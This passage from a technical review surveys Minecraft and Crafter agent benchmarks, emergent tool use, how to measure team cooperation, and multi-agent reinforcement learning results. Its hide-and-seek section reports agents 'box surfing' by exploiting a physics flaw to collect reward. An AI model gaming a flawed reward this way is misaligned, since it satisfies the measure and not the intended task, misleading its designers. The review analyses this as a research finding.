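| Dreamer 4 (2025) | 2,541 hours of recorded play | Predicted success on 20 tasks | Larger image; keyboard and mouse | Diamonds in 0.7% of 60-minute games |
| Voyager (2023) | GPT-4's general training | None | Game data; Mineflayer programs | A diamond tool in 1 of 3 runs |

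The last column doesn't give a fair ranking of the systems. Voyager has the highest rate, but it succeeded in only one of three runs, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 90%. Its row also counts making a diamond tool, while the others count only obtaining diamonds, and its runs were limited by the number of prompts rather than time in the game. Wang and colleagues declined to compare Voyager with agents that play from images, because it relies on Mineflayer to see and move. Dreamer 4 scored 0.3 points higher than DreamerV3, but it had twice as much time per game, harder controls and no practice in the real game, so the gap is weak evidence of which system is better.

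The systems also differ in how much computing power they need. Hafner and colleagues report that Video PreTraining used 720 graphics processors for nine days, while DreamerV3 used one processor. A laboratory that wants the best player could reasonably choose a different system from a laboratory that wants efficient learning.

The four agents that Faldor and colleagues ran in 2026 had diamonds within two hours, with no training designed for Minecraft, so getting diamonds is no longer the limit of what agents can do. The older experiments still help explain where a skill came from. DreamerV3 learned its skills in the game, whereas Voyager and the Gemini agents started with a language model already trained on text about it.

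### Tools that nobody rewarded

Points, a task or a written recipe prompted each of these systems to make particular tools. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, had already seen agents start using tools without such a prompt. At OpenAI, they trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with fixed walls and movable boxes and ramps. Each hider gained a point per step when all the hiders were out of sight and lost one when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers' scoring was the reverse. Agents earned nothing for touching objects.

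Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them. Another 75 million games later, the seekers learned to push ramps up to the shelters and jump in. Within another 10 million games, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the playground and locking them there before building anything.

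The researchers expected no further strategies after this, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, and ride it across the playground to the shelter. This "box surfing" relied on a quirk in the simulated physics. An agent could push itself forward even when it was off the ground, and if it was holding the box beneath it, the box moved too. The hiders eventually responded by locking all the boxes they could before building their shelter.

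Competition supplied the agents' tasks, as GPT-4 did in Voyager. Each successful strategy gave the other team a new problem, usually one only slightly harder than the last. Because teammates shared a reward, they also learned to divide the work. During the preparation time, teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more.

The method needed an enormous amount of practice, and fewer of the strategies appeared when the rooms and objects varied less. The skills also seem to have been fairly narrow. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues gave the trained agents separate tests of navigation, construction and keeping track of hidden objects. On some of these, the agents learned faster or did better than agents starting from scratch, but the differences were modest.

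In box surfing, the seekers found a use for an object that nobody had taught them, but they did it by exploiting a flaw in the simulation. They received the same reward whether they got in by climbing a ramp or by riding a box in a way that real physics would not allow. A designer who wants inventive tool use from this kind of training will have to check each invention separately for such exploits.

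### Known recipes and new uses

Mastering a tool can mean carrying out a known recipe or finding a use that nobody taught. The diamond results are mostly evidence that agents can carry out known recipes. Even behavior that looks inventive in Minecraft often has a precedent in human play. Baker and colleagues noticed their agent burning wooden pickaxes as fuel once it was ready to make iron ones, but it could have learned this from human players. Faldor and colleagues describe an agent in the Gemini run working out that the team could reach the dragon's crystals by stacking dirt, without a pickaxe. But players have long climbed on pillars of blocks, and in 2022 the Video PreTraining network learned to do it from videos.

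To distinguish invention from recall, a test needs situations where the written advice is wrong or missing. One way to create them is to change the recipes. Suppose a pickaxe needed leather instead of sticks, and the game's recipe book showed the change. An agent that read the book and went looking for a cow would be learning from the game, while one that kept trying sticks would be repeating what it had read about ordinary Minecraft. Craftax's changing potions already do something similar on a small scale. Voyager's copper swords suggest how recall can fail. The game had iron and gold swords, so a copper one was a sensible but wrong guess.

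*MineExplorer* also reduces the role of recall, by removing tasks that depend on knowledge of Minecraft. Ju and colleagues started with 3,382 short tasks and kept the 1,497 that Claude Opus 4.6 judged solvable with ordinary knowledge of the world. They then used the same model to combine these into tasks of one to four steps, each with its own small scene. The instructions state the goal but not all of its prerequisites, so an agent told to mine a block may have to realise that it must first prepare a tool. Human reviewers removed the faulty tasks, leaving 813.

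The researchers tested 18 models available by spring 2026, giving each up to three minutes of game time per task. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 77.7% of the one-step tasks but only 23.9% of the longer ones. Its success rate fell from 32.7% on two-step tasks to 20.7% on three-step tasks and 12.3% on four-step tasks.

Some decline is inevitable when several steps all have to succeed. If each step had kept the 77.7% success rate and the steps were independent, the model would have completed about 60% of two-step tasks and 36% of four-step tasks. It did much worse because it also failed individual steps more often, completing only 55% of them on average in the longer tasks. Extra time would probably not have helped much, because the tasks it did complete took an average of about seven seconds of game time.

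The ranking may be biased because Claude Opus 4.6 helped to select and build the tasks, and the reviewers judged them by watching recordings of the same model attempting them. If the reviewers mistook some of its failures for faults in the task, they would have removed tasks that were hard for it. Ju and colleagues argue that human review and scoring by fixed rules reduce the risk of bias. Such bias is less likely to explain the steep drop in performance on longer tasks, since the drop appeared for every model.

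The scores are also an imperfect measure of tool use. The researchers examined the steps that Claude Opus 4.6 had failed and found that the most common cause was that the model couldn't find its way to the target. Misunderstanding the goal accounted for only about 10%. A model may correctly identify that it needs a pickaxe but fail because it can't find a tree to get the wood. A better test of whether an agent can find a new use for a tool would put everything it needs within a few steps of where it starts.

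## How can a test show that agents cooperate?

A team of agents can succeed without cooperating. If four agents in Minecraft obtain a diamond, one of them may have made every tool and dug every tunnel while the other three wandered about. Or all four may have searched separately, each with its own furnace and pickaxe, until one got lucky. Scores often don't distinguish such teams from ones that cooperated. In Alem, for instance, a team gets full credit for an achievement as soon as any one agent reaches it.

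When agents search separately, it is harder to tell that they aren't cooperating, because extra agents help even when they ignore each other. If one agent has a 30% chance of finding a diamond within an hour, the chance that at least one of four independent agents finds one is $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%.

Whether a test shows cooperation also depends on how many models control the agents. *TeamCraft* (Long, Li and colleagues, 2024) has Minecraft agents build, clear, farm and smelt together under two arrangements. In one, a single model receives every agent's view and chooses all their actions. In the other, each agent has its own model, which receives only that agent's view and no information about its teammates except what they were carrying at the start. Success under the first arrangement looks more like one player controlling several characters than like cooperation.

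### Tasks that one agent can't finish

The most direct remedy is a task that needs more than one agent. Designers can create one by dividing the skills among the agents. In *Collab-Overcooked* (2025), a cooking game, the agents have different actions available and none can prepare the dish alone. Craftax-Coop also divides the skills, by giving agents fixed roles.

Designers can also split the information among the agents. In one task from *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), lava, water or snow is approaching and the team has to build a suitable shelter in time. The agents differ in how far they can see, how fast they move and what they can mine, so an agent that sees farther may have to tell a faster one what is coming and which blocks to fetch. Finally, designers can require agents to act at the same time, as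 in the Alem tasks that Tessera and colleagues call "hard", which give no reward for solo work.

A designer can easily believe that a task needs a team when one good agent could manage it. Yi and colleagues check this with a number they call collaboration necessity:

$$\mathcal{N} = \min_{a} \frac{1}{T_{\max}} \sum_{k} \frac{W_k}{r_{a,k}}$$

Here $W_k$ is the amount of work of type $k$ (blocks to mine, or enemy health to wear down), $r_{a,k}$ is the speed at which agent $a$ does that work, and $T_{\max}$ is the time limit. $\mathcal{N}$ is the time the fastest agent would need to do all the work alone, divided by the time limit. If that agent would need 400 seconds of mining and the limit is 300, $\mathcal{N}$ is 1.33 and no agent can finish alone. The estimate leaves out walking and planning, so a single agent also can't finish some tasks with a value below 1 in time.

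Yi and colleagues calculated a value of zero for the combat, harvesting and building tasks in MineLand, an earlier set of multi-agent Minecraft tasks. Their own three types of task average between 1.11 and 1.42. A type that averages 1.11 could still include tasks that one agent could finish, so checking each task would be safer than checking each type.

Tasks that require cooperation can show only that agents are able to work together when they have no alternative, and in most of Minecraft they have one. *Beyond Task Success* therefore adds kitchens to *Collab-Overcooked* in which either agent could finish the dish alone and working together only saves effort. Alem's "soft" tasks offer a similar choice, with a bonus for joint work. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because the joint option is better only for a player who is fairly sure the other will also choose it. Agents that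 never take the bonus may be bad at coordinating, or they may have correctly judged that their teammates wouldn't do their part. Their results on the hard tasks help to distinguish these two explanations.

### Playing alone and playing in silence

If a task can be done alone, the team needs a solo agent to compare itself with. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Decentralized Generative Agents with Adaptive Hierarchical Knowledge Graph for Cooperative Planning*, ran this comparison in their own multi-player version of Crafter, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. They counted the steps until at least one agent had a diamond, averaged over ten runs:

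| Agents | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| One | 140 | – |
| Two | 150 | 121 |
| Six | 141 | 85 |

The paper's abstract gives much larger savings than this table, with two agents taking 63% fewer steps and six taking 74% fewer. Those figures compare the teams with a solo agent that had a simpler memory and took 335 steps. A fair solo baseline differs from the team only in having no teammates. Against a solo agent with the same memory as the team members, the savings were 14% and 39%.

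Even the 14% is uncertain, because the results varied so much from run to run. The gap of 19 steps between one agent and two has a standard error of about 15, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap of 55 steps for six agents has a standard error of about 13, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The silent teams make it possible to tell whether the talking team's gain came from the messages or from having more agents. Six agents that couldn't exchange messages took as long as one to find a diamond, although six searchers ought to find one sooner. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the agents competing for the same resources and doing the same jobs.

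But switching off the communication system also removed the team's division of labour, in which the first agent made tools for the others and each later agent prioritised helping the one before it. A cleaner test would keep these roles in every agent's instructions and block only the messages.

Tessera and colleagues came closer to that in Alem. They removed the message channel and scored joint tasks separately from ordinary ones. Without messages, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about 70% of its score on joint tasks and only 16% on the rest, which is good evidence that its agents were using messages to coordinate. If the joint score had not dropped, the result would have been harder to interpret, because agents can also cooperate by watching each other.

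### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that always play together can develop habits that work only with each other. If the same miner always leaves stone at the same spot, its partner can learn to go there without understanding anything about miners. Copies of one language model have a less obvious advantage because each is likely to reason like the others.

Tessera and colleagues tested cooperation by putting different models on the same team. Each mixed team's baseline was the average of the scores its three models got when each played with two copies of itself. All six mixed teams scored below their baselines on joint tasks. Part of the shortfall can come from giving a model the wrong role. When the researchers rotated the roles in one team, its score on joint tasks rose from 5.0% to 8.6% of the maximum, still below the baseline of 11.9%. If a partner test doesn't rotate roles, a low score could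 result from making the wrong model the warrior rather than from poor cooperation.

Models in a mixed team aren't completely unfamiliar with each other either, since they all had the same rules and message format. Long and colleagues varied team size instead, training models on demonstrations by two or three agents and reserving four-agent tasks for testing. A harder test would add a partner that follows a sensible but unusual plan, such as gathering all the food before anyone mines.

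### Who helped whom

Games can log every gift, rescue and shared tool, and a full log quickly shows whether one agent did everything. Counting friendly acts is less useful. In Alem, Tessera and colleagues counted how often agents traded with and revived one another. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 traded more than any other model, but at the hardest setting its score on joint tasks was less than a quarter of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

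Counting gifts can overstate cooperation, because a gift helps only if the recipient needs it and uses it. Two agents could score highly by passing the same log back and forth. A better record would show why each item was given and how it was used. For example, it might show that a warrior asked for a diamond, a miner sent one, and the warrior made a sword with it. Researchers could also rerun the game with one agent idle. If the team does just as well, that agent probably contributed little.

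### How much faster should a team be?

For tasks that a lone agent can finish, speed-up is the solo time divided by the team's time. Efficiency is speed-up divided by the number of agents, $N$:

$$S(N) = \frac{T(1)}{T(N)}, \qquad E(N) = \frac{S(N)}{N}$$

Four agents that finish four times as fast as one have an efficiency of 100%. Few tasks in a technology tree allow that, because nobody can mine diamonds while the team is still waiting for its first iron pickaxe. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, borrow a formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, to work out the most that a team could achieve. If a fraction $p$ of the work can be shared out and the rest must be done in sequence, then

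$$S(N) \le \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

Suppose a task takes one agent 60 minutes, and 40% of the work must be done in sequence. That part takes 24 minutes, so no team can finish faster than that, however many agents it has. Four agents can divide the other 36 minutes into nine each, so they need at least 33 minutes, a speed-up of 1.82. A team that takes 36 minutes has a speed-up of 1.67 and an efficiency (speed-up divided by number of agents) of only 42%. Perfect teamwork would have reached just 45%, so the low efficiency is mostly due to the task, not poor cooperation.

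In a game, $p$ is hard to know. Mieczkowski and colleagues set it themselves by designing coding projects with 20 parts and choosing which parts depended on which. They gave the projects to teams of up to five language-model agents. When the researchers assigned the parts in advance, the median speed-up over a single agent was 1.36. When the agents had to divide the work themselves, it was 0.88, so the typical team was slower than a single agent. Agents overwrote each other's files, redid finished work, and started on parts whose prerequisites didn't exist yet. All of these mistakes have equivalents in Minecraft. For example, an agent might redo finished work by building a second furnace that nobody needs.

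This experiment also shows why speed-up isn't a measure of cooperation. The faster teams had less to settle among themselves because someone else had divided the work. Speed-up also doesn't account for how much text the agents process. On the projects with the most sequential work, teams with assigned parts were on average 1.13 times as fast as one agent but processed 5.83 times as much text.

A team in a survival game can even exceed the limit, since the formula holds only if the team and the solo agent do the same work. A solo agent that falls into lava has to make its pickaxe again, and the extra time raises the speed-up of any team that avoided the lava. Speed-up also can't be calculated when the solo agent never finishes, so researchers then have to compare how often each succeeds.

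### What a few runs can prove

Long games are expensive, so researchers often run only a handful. Suppose a team succeeds in all of its $n$ runs. The lowest true success rate compatible with that result, at 95% one-sided confidence, is the rate $p$ at which such a perfect record would still turn up one time in 20:

$$p^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

At 95% confidence, one success in one run is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a rate as low as 55%, and ten in ten with 74%. A team would need 29 successes without a failure to establish a rate of at least 90%. One success is enough if the test only needs to show that the task is possible.

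The calculation is valid only if the researchers fixed the number of runs beforehand and counted all of them. If they kept trying until a team won and then reported the win, the true rate could be far lower than 5%.

Comparing teams takes even more runs. Suppose a team that can send messages succeeds in five runs out of five, and a silent team in three out of five. If messages made no difference, the messaging team would still do this well 22% of the time, given eight successes in total. With five runs each, it would take something like five successes against one to make chance an unlikely explanation, since a split like that would occur only about 2% of the time if messages made no difference.

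Playing both conditions in the same set of generated worlds makes the comparison fairer, because it prevents one team from getting all the maps with iron near the starting point. Scores on a scale also give more information than success or failure. Tessera and colleagues used 20 games per difficulty setting for most models and 10 for the ones they had to pay for. Ten games were enough to distinguish Gemini 3.1 Pro from GPT-5.4 on joint tasks, but Gemini's score at the hardest setting could still plausibly be anywhere from 13.5% to 21.5%.

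### Measuring the result or the process

Success, time and score are outcome measures. Process measures describe what happened during the task, and designers need them to fix a team. Two teams may both fail to get a diamond and receive the same score, even though one needs better planning because nobody made an iron pickaxe and the other needs better timing because an agent walked off a moment too soon.

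EmCoop, a framework for studying cooperation among language-model agents, makes this distinction measurable. It synchronizes the agents' plans and messages with their actions in the game, so a researcher can see when a conversation changed what an agent did. A joint task explicitly requires enough agents to have the right tool, be close enough to the target, and act at the same time, and researchers can check every attempt against each condition. In the example above, the first team would fail on tools and the second on distance or timing.

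*Beyond Task Success* applies a similar approach to cooking and finds that teams with high success rates often repeated work, answered requests late or never answered them. A test that scored only outcomes would still rate those teams highly. They might be the first to fail under a tighter time limit, but confirming that would take a separate test.

Process measures can mislead too. Mieczkowski and colleagues counted rounds in which agents sent messages but completed nothing, and found more of them in the teams that organised themselves. A measure that rewarded conversation would have ranked those teams higher. Process measures can also miss help that involves no messages or requests. If an agent leaves a crafting table where its teammate will need one, only a record of who later used the table would show that it helped.

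## What do agents trained by trial and error learn about cooperating?

Teams trained by reinforcement learning learn some cooperation, mostly the kind that brings a reward within a few steps, such as passing a teammate the stone for a sword. They are much worse at cooperation that brings rewards later, such as keeping everyone supplied with water. This is partly because each agent can learn little about the effects of its own actions from a shared, delayed reward.

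### The formal model of a team

Researchers describe a fully cooperative team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Al Omari and colleagues write it as a list of six elements:

$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{T}, n \rangle$$

In Craftax-Coop, these have the following meanings:

- $n$ is the number of agents, which is three.
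- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment, including every block on all nine floors and everything the agents carry.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. All the agents choose one at the same time.
- $\mathcal{T}$ is the transition function. It takes the current state and the agents' actions and gives the probability of each possible next state.
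- $\mathcal{O}$ is the observation function, which determines what each agent sees of the state.
- $\mathcal{R}$ is the reward function, which gives the whole team a single number.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions, not on anything earlier. An agent still needs a memory, because it never sees the whole state. A Forager that passed a lake 50 steps ago can't go back for water unless it remembers where the lake was.

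Agents in a Dec-POMDP share a single reward, so none can gain at another's expense. When a team does badly, the cause is therefore a lack of skill rather than selfishness. If each agent has its own reward, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game, in which agents can compete as well as cooperate. MAC, the single-floor game by Ye and colleagues, is normally of this kind.

### Three training methods

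Two of the methods that Al Omari and colleagues tested build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO trains a policy alongside a critic, which predicts how much reward will follow. After a batch of play, it compares the two:

$$\text{advantage} = \text{reward that followed} - \text{reward the critic predicted}$$

Actions with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage less likely. PPO also limits the size of each update to keep one lucky batch from ruining a working policy. When Tessera and colleagues trained teams in Alem, for instance, changing an action's probability by more than about 20% in one update did not improve the training objective any further.

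In independent PPO (IPPO), each agent learns separately, and its critic uses only that agent's observations. The agent treats its teammates as part of the environment. This is simple, but the environment keeps changing because the teammates are learning too.

Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) gives the critic information about the whole team during training. If the Miner has just found diamonds, the critic can raise its prediction, and the Warrior is less likely to get credit for whatever it was doing when the points arrived. The policies use only local observations, so the agents can play without the critic after training. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution.

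The parallelised Q-network (PQN) has no separate policy. It estimates the value of each action, meaning the total reward to expect after taking it, and usually picks the action with the highest value. For teams, Al Omari and colleagues combined it with value decomposition, which treats the value of a joint action as a sum:

$$Q_{\text{team}} = Q_1 + Q_2 + \dots + Q_n$$

Training adjusts the individual values until their sum matches the team's reward. Each agent can then pick the action with its own highest value, and together these actions give the team the highest sum.

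However, adding up a separate value for each agent can't represent every kind of teamwork. Suppose two agents earn 10 points if both work at a forge and nothing otherwise. The team values for "both work" and "both wait" must then add up to 10, while those for the two cases in which only one works must add up to 0. But both totals contain the same four numbers, one for each agent working and one for each agent waiting, so they can't differ. Value decomposition can therefore only approximate the team values in such a task.

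### Two credit problems

Sharing a reward makes it harder for an agent to tell what its own actions achieved. Suppose that an action raises an agent's expected reward by $\delta$, and that this reward varies from game to game with standard deviation $\sigma$. The signal-to-noise ratio is $\delta/\sigma$. If $n$ agents share rewards that are independent and equally variable, their variances add up, and the ratio becomes

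$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{n\sigma^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \cdot \frac{\delta}{\sigma}$$

With four agents, the ratio is half as large, so an agent needs four times as many games to measure the effect equally well. MAPPO's critic can remove the need for some of these extra games by predicting the teammates' rewards.

But with individual rewards, a Miner that gives away a stone gets nothing when the Warrior turns it into a sword, so it has no direct reason to learn to give. With a shared reward, the Miner benefits from the sword too, but its reward also depends on everything else its teammates do, which makes the effect of the gift harder to detect.

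Delay weakens the signal further. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, which Tessera and colleagues used for all their methods, a reward 200 steps away counts for

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

or 13% of its value. Thirst works on about this timescale. In Alem, which is built on Craftax-Coop, a character loses a point of water every 20 to 30 steps and starts to lose health when none is left. A character with nine points therefore comes to harm 180 to 270 steps after its last drink. If a Forager fails to supply a teammate, the lost reward reaches it with both handicaps. In a team of three, the signal would be about 8% as strong as that from an immediate reward of its own ($0.13/\sqrt{3}$).

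### More agents, lower scores

Al Omari and colleagues first trained MAPPO teams of up to four agents in Craftax-MA, where every agent has the same abilities. They trained each team for a billion steps and repeated every experiment three times. They scaled the number of creatures with the number of agents so that the game would not be easier for larger teams.

Every team earned less than 15% of the maximum. The average return per agent fell as the team grew, and it fell more when agents shared rewards than when each kept its own. The researchers attribute the difference to noise in the shared reward, which fits the calculation above.

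Noise can't explain the whole decline, because agents with individual rewards don't receive their teammates' points. Al Omari and colleagues suspect that agents were competing for resources. In the larger teams with individual rewards, agents were less likely to collect food, water and stone. Adding agents brings more competition as well as more help, and in these teams the competition apparently outweighed the help.

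### Trading stone and dying of thirst

Craftax-Coop's fixed roles and trading make cooperation much more valuable. The researchers compared all three methods in it, again with a billion steps and three repetitions. The methods' final returns were similar. MAPPO learned fastest at first but finished lowest, even though its agents traded most. IPPO's agents traded less, and PQN's traded least.

Some trades were clearly useful. A Warrior can make a stone sword only with stone from the Miner. The MAPPO team made these swords more often than the IPPO team, and the PQN team made none. This is good evidence that agents can learn to trade for a purpose without anyone showing them how.

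Yet the extra trading did not bring a higher return. A stone sword is only one achievement among dozens, and it does not keep a Warrior from dying of thirst. Al Omari and colleagues watched fully trained teams and found that most agents died of thirst or hunger, although a Forager could have sent them food and water. Receiving stone for a sword helps almost at once, whereas receiving water prevents a death a couple of hundred steps later, so the agents may have learned only the trades whose benefits they could detect.

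The researchers tested the role of delay by adding an immediate reward. The team gained 0.1 points for each unit of food or water an agent acquired and lost 0.1 for each unit used up. Agents couldn't build up this reward by drinking repeatedly, because their capacity was limited and they had to lose points by using up supplies before they could gain points by replacing them. Returns rose noticeably. The agents were evidently capable of obtaining more food and water, but ordinary training hadn't taught them that it was worthwhile.

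Training MAPPO for another four billion steps raised its return by only 2% of the maximum. By the end, agents reached the third of the nine levels in fewer than 2% of games. Agents receive no reward from levels they never reach, so this looks more like a failure of exploration than of teamwork.

A low return in Craftax-Coop is therefore weak evidence that a team can't cooperate, and frequent trading is weak evidence that it will do well. The ranking of the methods is also uncertain. The scores were close, and MAPPO ran out of memory and had to train on fewer parallel copies of the game, which might have lowered its score.

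Even so, it is surprising that MAPPO's better-informed critic gave it no advantage in the final score. Al Omari and colleagues conclude that researchers have fitted the method too closely to a few popular tests. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) offers some support for this view. It examined IPPO and MAPPO in 37 scenarios from five other families of cooperative tasks. In more than half, policies without memory did as well as those with it. A method can score well on such tasks without being able to handle the partial observability that a Dec-POMDP is supposed to capture.

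### Learning from skilled companions

Ye and colleagues tested whether agents in MAC learn by watching experts, as people often do. They trained expert agents with IPPO, froze their policies and put a new agent in the same world to learn. The new agent could see the experts for the whole game in some runs, for only the first 50 steps in others, and not at all in the rest. The experts still played normally when invisible and left their crafting tables behind, so the new agent had the same access to tools in every condition.

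The researchers also tried giving the agent an extra training task, predicting what the other players would do next, to get it to pay attention to them. The table shows the average number of achievements per game, out of 22.

| When the new agent could see the experts | Ordinary training | With the prediction task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 15.44 | – |
| First 50 steps | 14.68 | 15.12 |
| Whole game | 14.44 | 15.44 |

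Seeing the experts made no clear difference, since each score has a margin of error of about 1.3. Ye and colleagues summarise the results in a "cultural transmission" score:

$$CT = \frac{(A_{\text{whole}} + A_{\text{first 50}})/2 - A_{\text{never}}}{E}$$

The three $A$ terms are the new agent's scores when it sees the experts for the whole game, for the first 50 steps, or never. $E$ is the expert's own score. A value of 0 means the agent gained nothing from seeing the experts. The result was −0.056 with ordinary training and −0.010 with the prediction task, each with an error of about 0.08.

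This test could hardly have detected social learning, though, because the experts averaged only 15.84 achievements, 0.4 more than the agent that never saw them. Even if the new agent had learned everything the experts knew, $CT$ would have risen to just 0.025, well within the margin of error. The study does show that the experts gave no large boost to the final score. Stopping training early, or using experts far ahead of what the agent can learn alone, would better test whether experts help an agent learn faster.

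Ye and colleagues suggest that the agents were seldom close enough to watch one another. When the researchers gave agents extra reward for staying in view of each other, the agents stayed closer together but received less reward from the game itself, probably because a group that moves together explores less and has to share what it finds.

### Using other agents' tables

In a separate experiment, four agents learned from scratch in the same world. When an agent used a crafting table, it had placed that table itself less than 10% of the time. The figure would be about 25% if agents chose tables without regard to who had placed them. The four agents had roughly the same overall score as an agent playing alone, but they were more likely to reach some of the harder achievements, such as placing a furnace and collecting coal.

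The rewards explain much of this. An agent earns a point for the first table it places and nothing for later ones, so when it needs a table again, it saves wood by using one that is already there. The agent that built it had already earned its own point and helped the others only as a by-product. Ye and colleagues call this implicit cooperation. The help is real, but it doesn't show that the builder learned to be helpful. To show that, an agent would have to place tables where others need them, even when it gains nothing.

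The researchers then changed the incentives. Sharing the reward among all four agents reduced the number of achievements, which they also attributed to a noisier signal. Achievements also fell in a competitive version, where an agent gained a point for hitting another agent and lost half a point for being hit.

The competitive result is weaker evidence about rivalry than it might seem, because an agent could do well by fighting instead of making tools. One hit earned as much reward as a new achievement, and two agents trading hits would each make a net gain of about half a point per exchange.

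### Competition and specialisation in Neural MMO

Competition had a better effect in the first version of Neural MMO. In *Neural MMO*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) gave agents one point for every step they stayed alive and no other reward. Food was limited, and an agent that damaged another took some of its food and water. The researchers trained agents in worlds capped at 16, 32, 64 or 128 agents, then compared how long agents from different experiments lived in the same world. Agents from the more crowded worlds always did better.

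The more crowded experiments also had more populations, meaning groups of agents with separate neural networks, so the tournament can't separate the effect of crowding from that of variety. Suarez and colleagues therefore varied the two separately on a fixed map. With more agents, each had to go farther to find uneaten food, and together they explored more of the map. Adding populations tended to make each one settle in its own region. On maps that changed from game to game, the effect on exploration was much less obvious, because even small populations explored well.

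These agents specialised to avoid one another, whereas agents in a team that divides its work do different jobs and depend on each other's results. In *Specialization and Exchange in Neural MMO*, Suarez and Isola (2022) created the conditions for this by giving the game eight professions, each of which needs goods that others produce. But the agents they supplied for these professions followed human-written scripts, so their trade was not evidence of learning.

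The best agents that contestants trained for the 2023 Neural MMO competition didn't give each other items or gold. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* reports that the joint winners completed about 25% of their tasks in the final, compared with 6% for the organisers' baseline. Both had disabled the actions for giving. One said gifts didn't help in a contest without teamwork, and the other said removing them left fewer actions to explore. The third-placed entrant added a small reward for gifts and a communication channel between agents, and completed 13%. The entries differed in too many other ways to attribute that gap to the gifts, but the winners' choice made sense because a gift would normally help only the recipient.

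### Newer methods

Research from 2026 has made progress on parts of the problem, mainly with single agents. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) addresses delayed rewards. In its version of Crafter, an agent received all its points for technology achievements at the end of the game, and ordinary PPO failed to learn. The paper's explanatory world model assigns credit to the earlier events that account for the reward. It earned about twice as much as a competing method for redistributing credit over 1,000 steps, but the two were close over 150 steps. Craftax-Coop's thirst problem is a natural next test, although the method would also have to identify which agent deserved the credit.

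*Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) improves the simulation in which an agent practises. After a million steps, its agent earned 7.1% of the maximum in single-player Craftax, more than agents trained with earlier world models earned in the same number of steps. Al Omari and colleagues gave their teams a thousand times as much practice. If the method worked equally well for several agents, researchers could test far more team designs, but the simulation would also have to predict what teammates will do.

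The closest advance for teams comes from the game Alem, where Tessera and colleagues trained HyperMARL-IPPO, a form of independent PPO. One network generates a separate policy for each agent, so agents can specialise without learning everything separately. After three billion steps it had reached 18% of the maximum at the hardest setting and was still improving, while MAPPO in Craftax-Coop had levelled off after one billion. The games and rewards differ, so this doesn't show that HyperMARL-IPPO would do better than MAPPO in Craftax-Coop.

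## How well do language-model agents cooperate on set tasks?

Language-model agents can complete short shared tasks in Minecraft, especially in pairs. In tests published up to June 2026, they did much worse in larger teams and when they had to act at the same moment or react quickly. Their failures have four main causes: missing information, delay, poor division of work and weak individual skill. Each needs a different remedy, and a low score alone doesn't show which one a team needs.

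### Five benchmarks

*Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham and colleagues, 2025) presents MineCollab, a set of cooking, crafting and building tasks. Agents choose from 47 ready-made commands, such as giving four logs to a named player. They have to request most information, even about what they are carrying. Only two agents can talk at a time, so larger teams pass information along in pairs.

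In *PillagerBench* (Schipper, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), two teams of two compete in two-minute matches. In one game, teams harvest mushrooms, which stop regrowing unless the team keeps clearing slime blocks. In the other, they farm, cook and hand in up to three kinds of food. The opponents follow fixed scripts, and some sabotage the other team, for instance by breaking its mushrooms.

The other three benchmarks are TeamCraft, Alem and TickingCollabBench. Besides the shelter task, the timed tasks in TickingCollabBench, by Yi and colleagues, require teams to mine blocks before they vanish and to fight a boss that keeps summoning helpers.

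| Benchmark | Agents | What they see and do | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeamCraft (December 2024) | 2–4 | Images and inventory; eight ready-made actions | Trained models completed under 40% of smelting tasks; GPT-4o failed almost everything |
| MineCollab (April 2025) | 2–5 | Text; 47 commands | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: cooking 64%, crafting 47%, building 36%. GPT-4o: 40%, 17%, 31% |
| PillagerBench (2025) | Two teams of 2 | Text; programs | Best GPT-4o team: 46% win rate against scripts |
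| TickingCollabBench (June 2026) | 2–8 | Data on nearby objects; ready-made actions | GPT-5.1: 28–62% if the game waits for the model, 5–15% if it doesn't (one model planning for the team) |
| Alem (June 2026) | 3 | Text; 60 actions | Average of 13 models: about 6% of the maximum reward. Gemini 3.1 Pro: 15–19% |

MineCollab's building score is the share of the blueprint the team got right, while its other two scores are based on completed tasks. All these results are older than the four-agent team that finished Minecraft in October 2026, so they are better evidence of why teams fail than of how often teams using the newest models fail.

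### A campfire that two agents failed to make

In one MineCollab task, two agents called Andy and Jill had to make a campfire, which takes three logs, three sticks and a piece of coal or charcoal. Both ran on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The scaffold gave each agent the goal, a list of its starting items, the available commands, and an instruction to start a conversation immediately and share resources. White and colleagues let only Andy look up the recipe.

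| | Andy | Jill |
|---|---|---|
| Can look up the recipe | Yes | No |
| Has | 32 sticks | Coal |
| Needs to learn | That Jill has coal | That Andy needs the coal and nothing else is missing |
| Needs to say | "Please give me one piece of coal" | "I have coal" |

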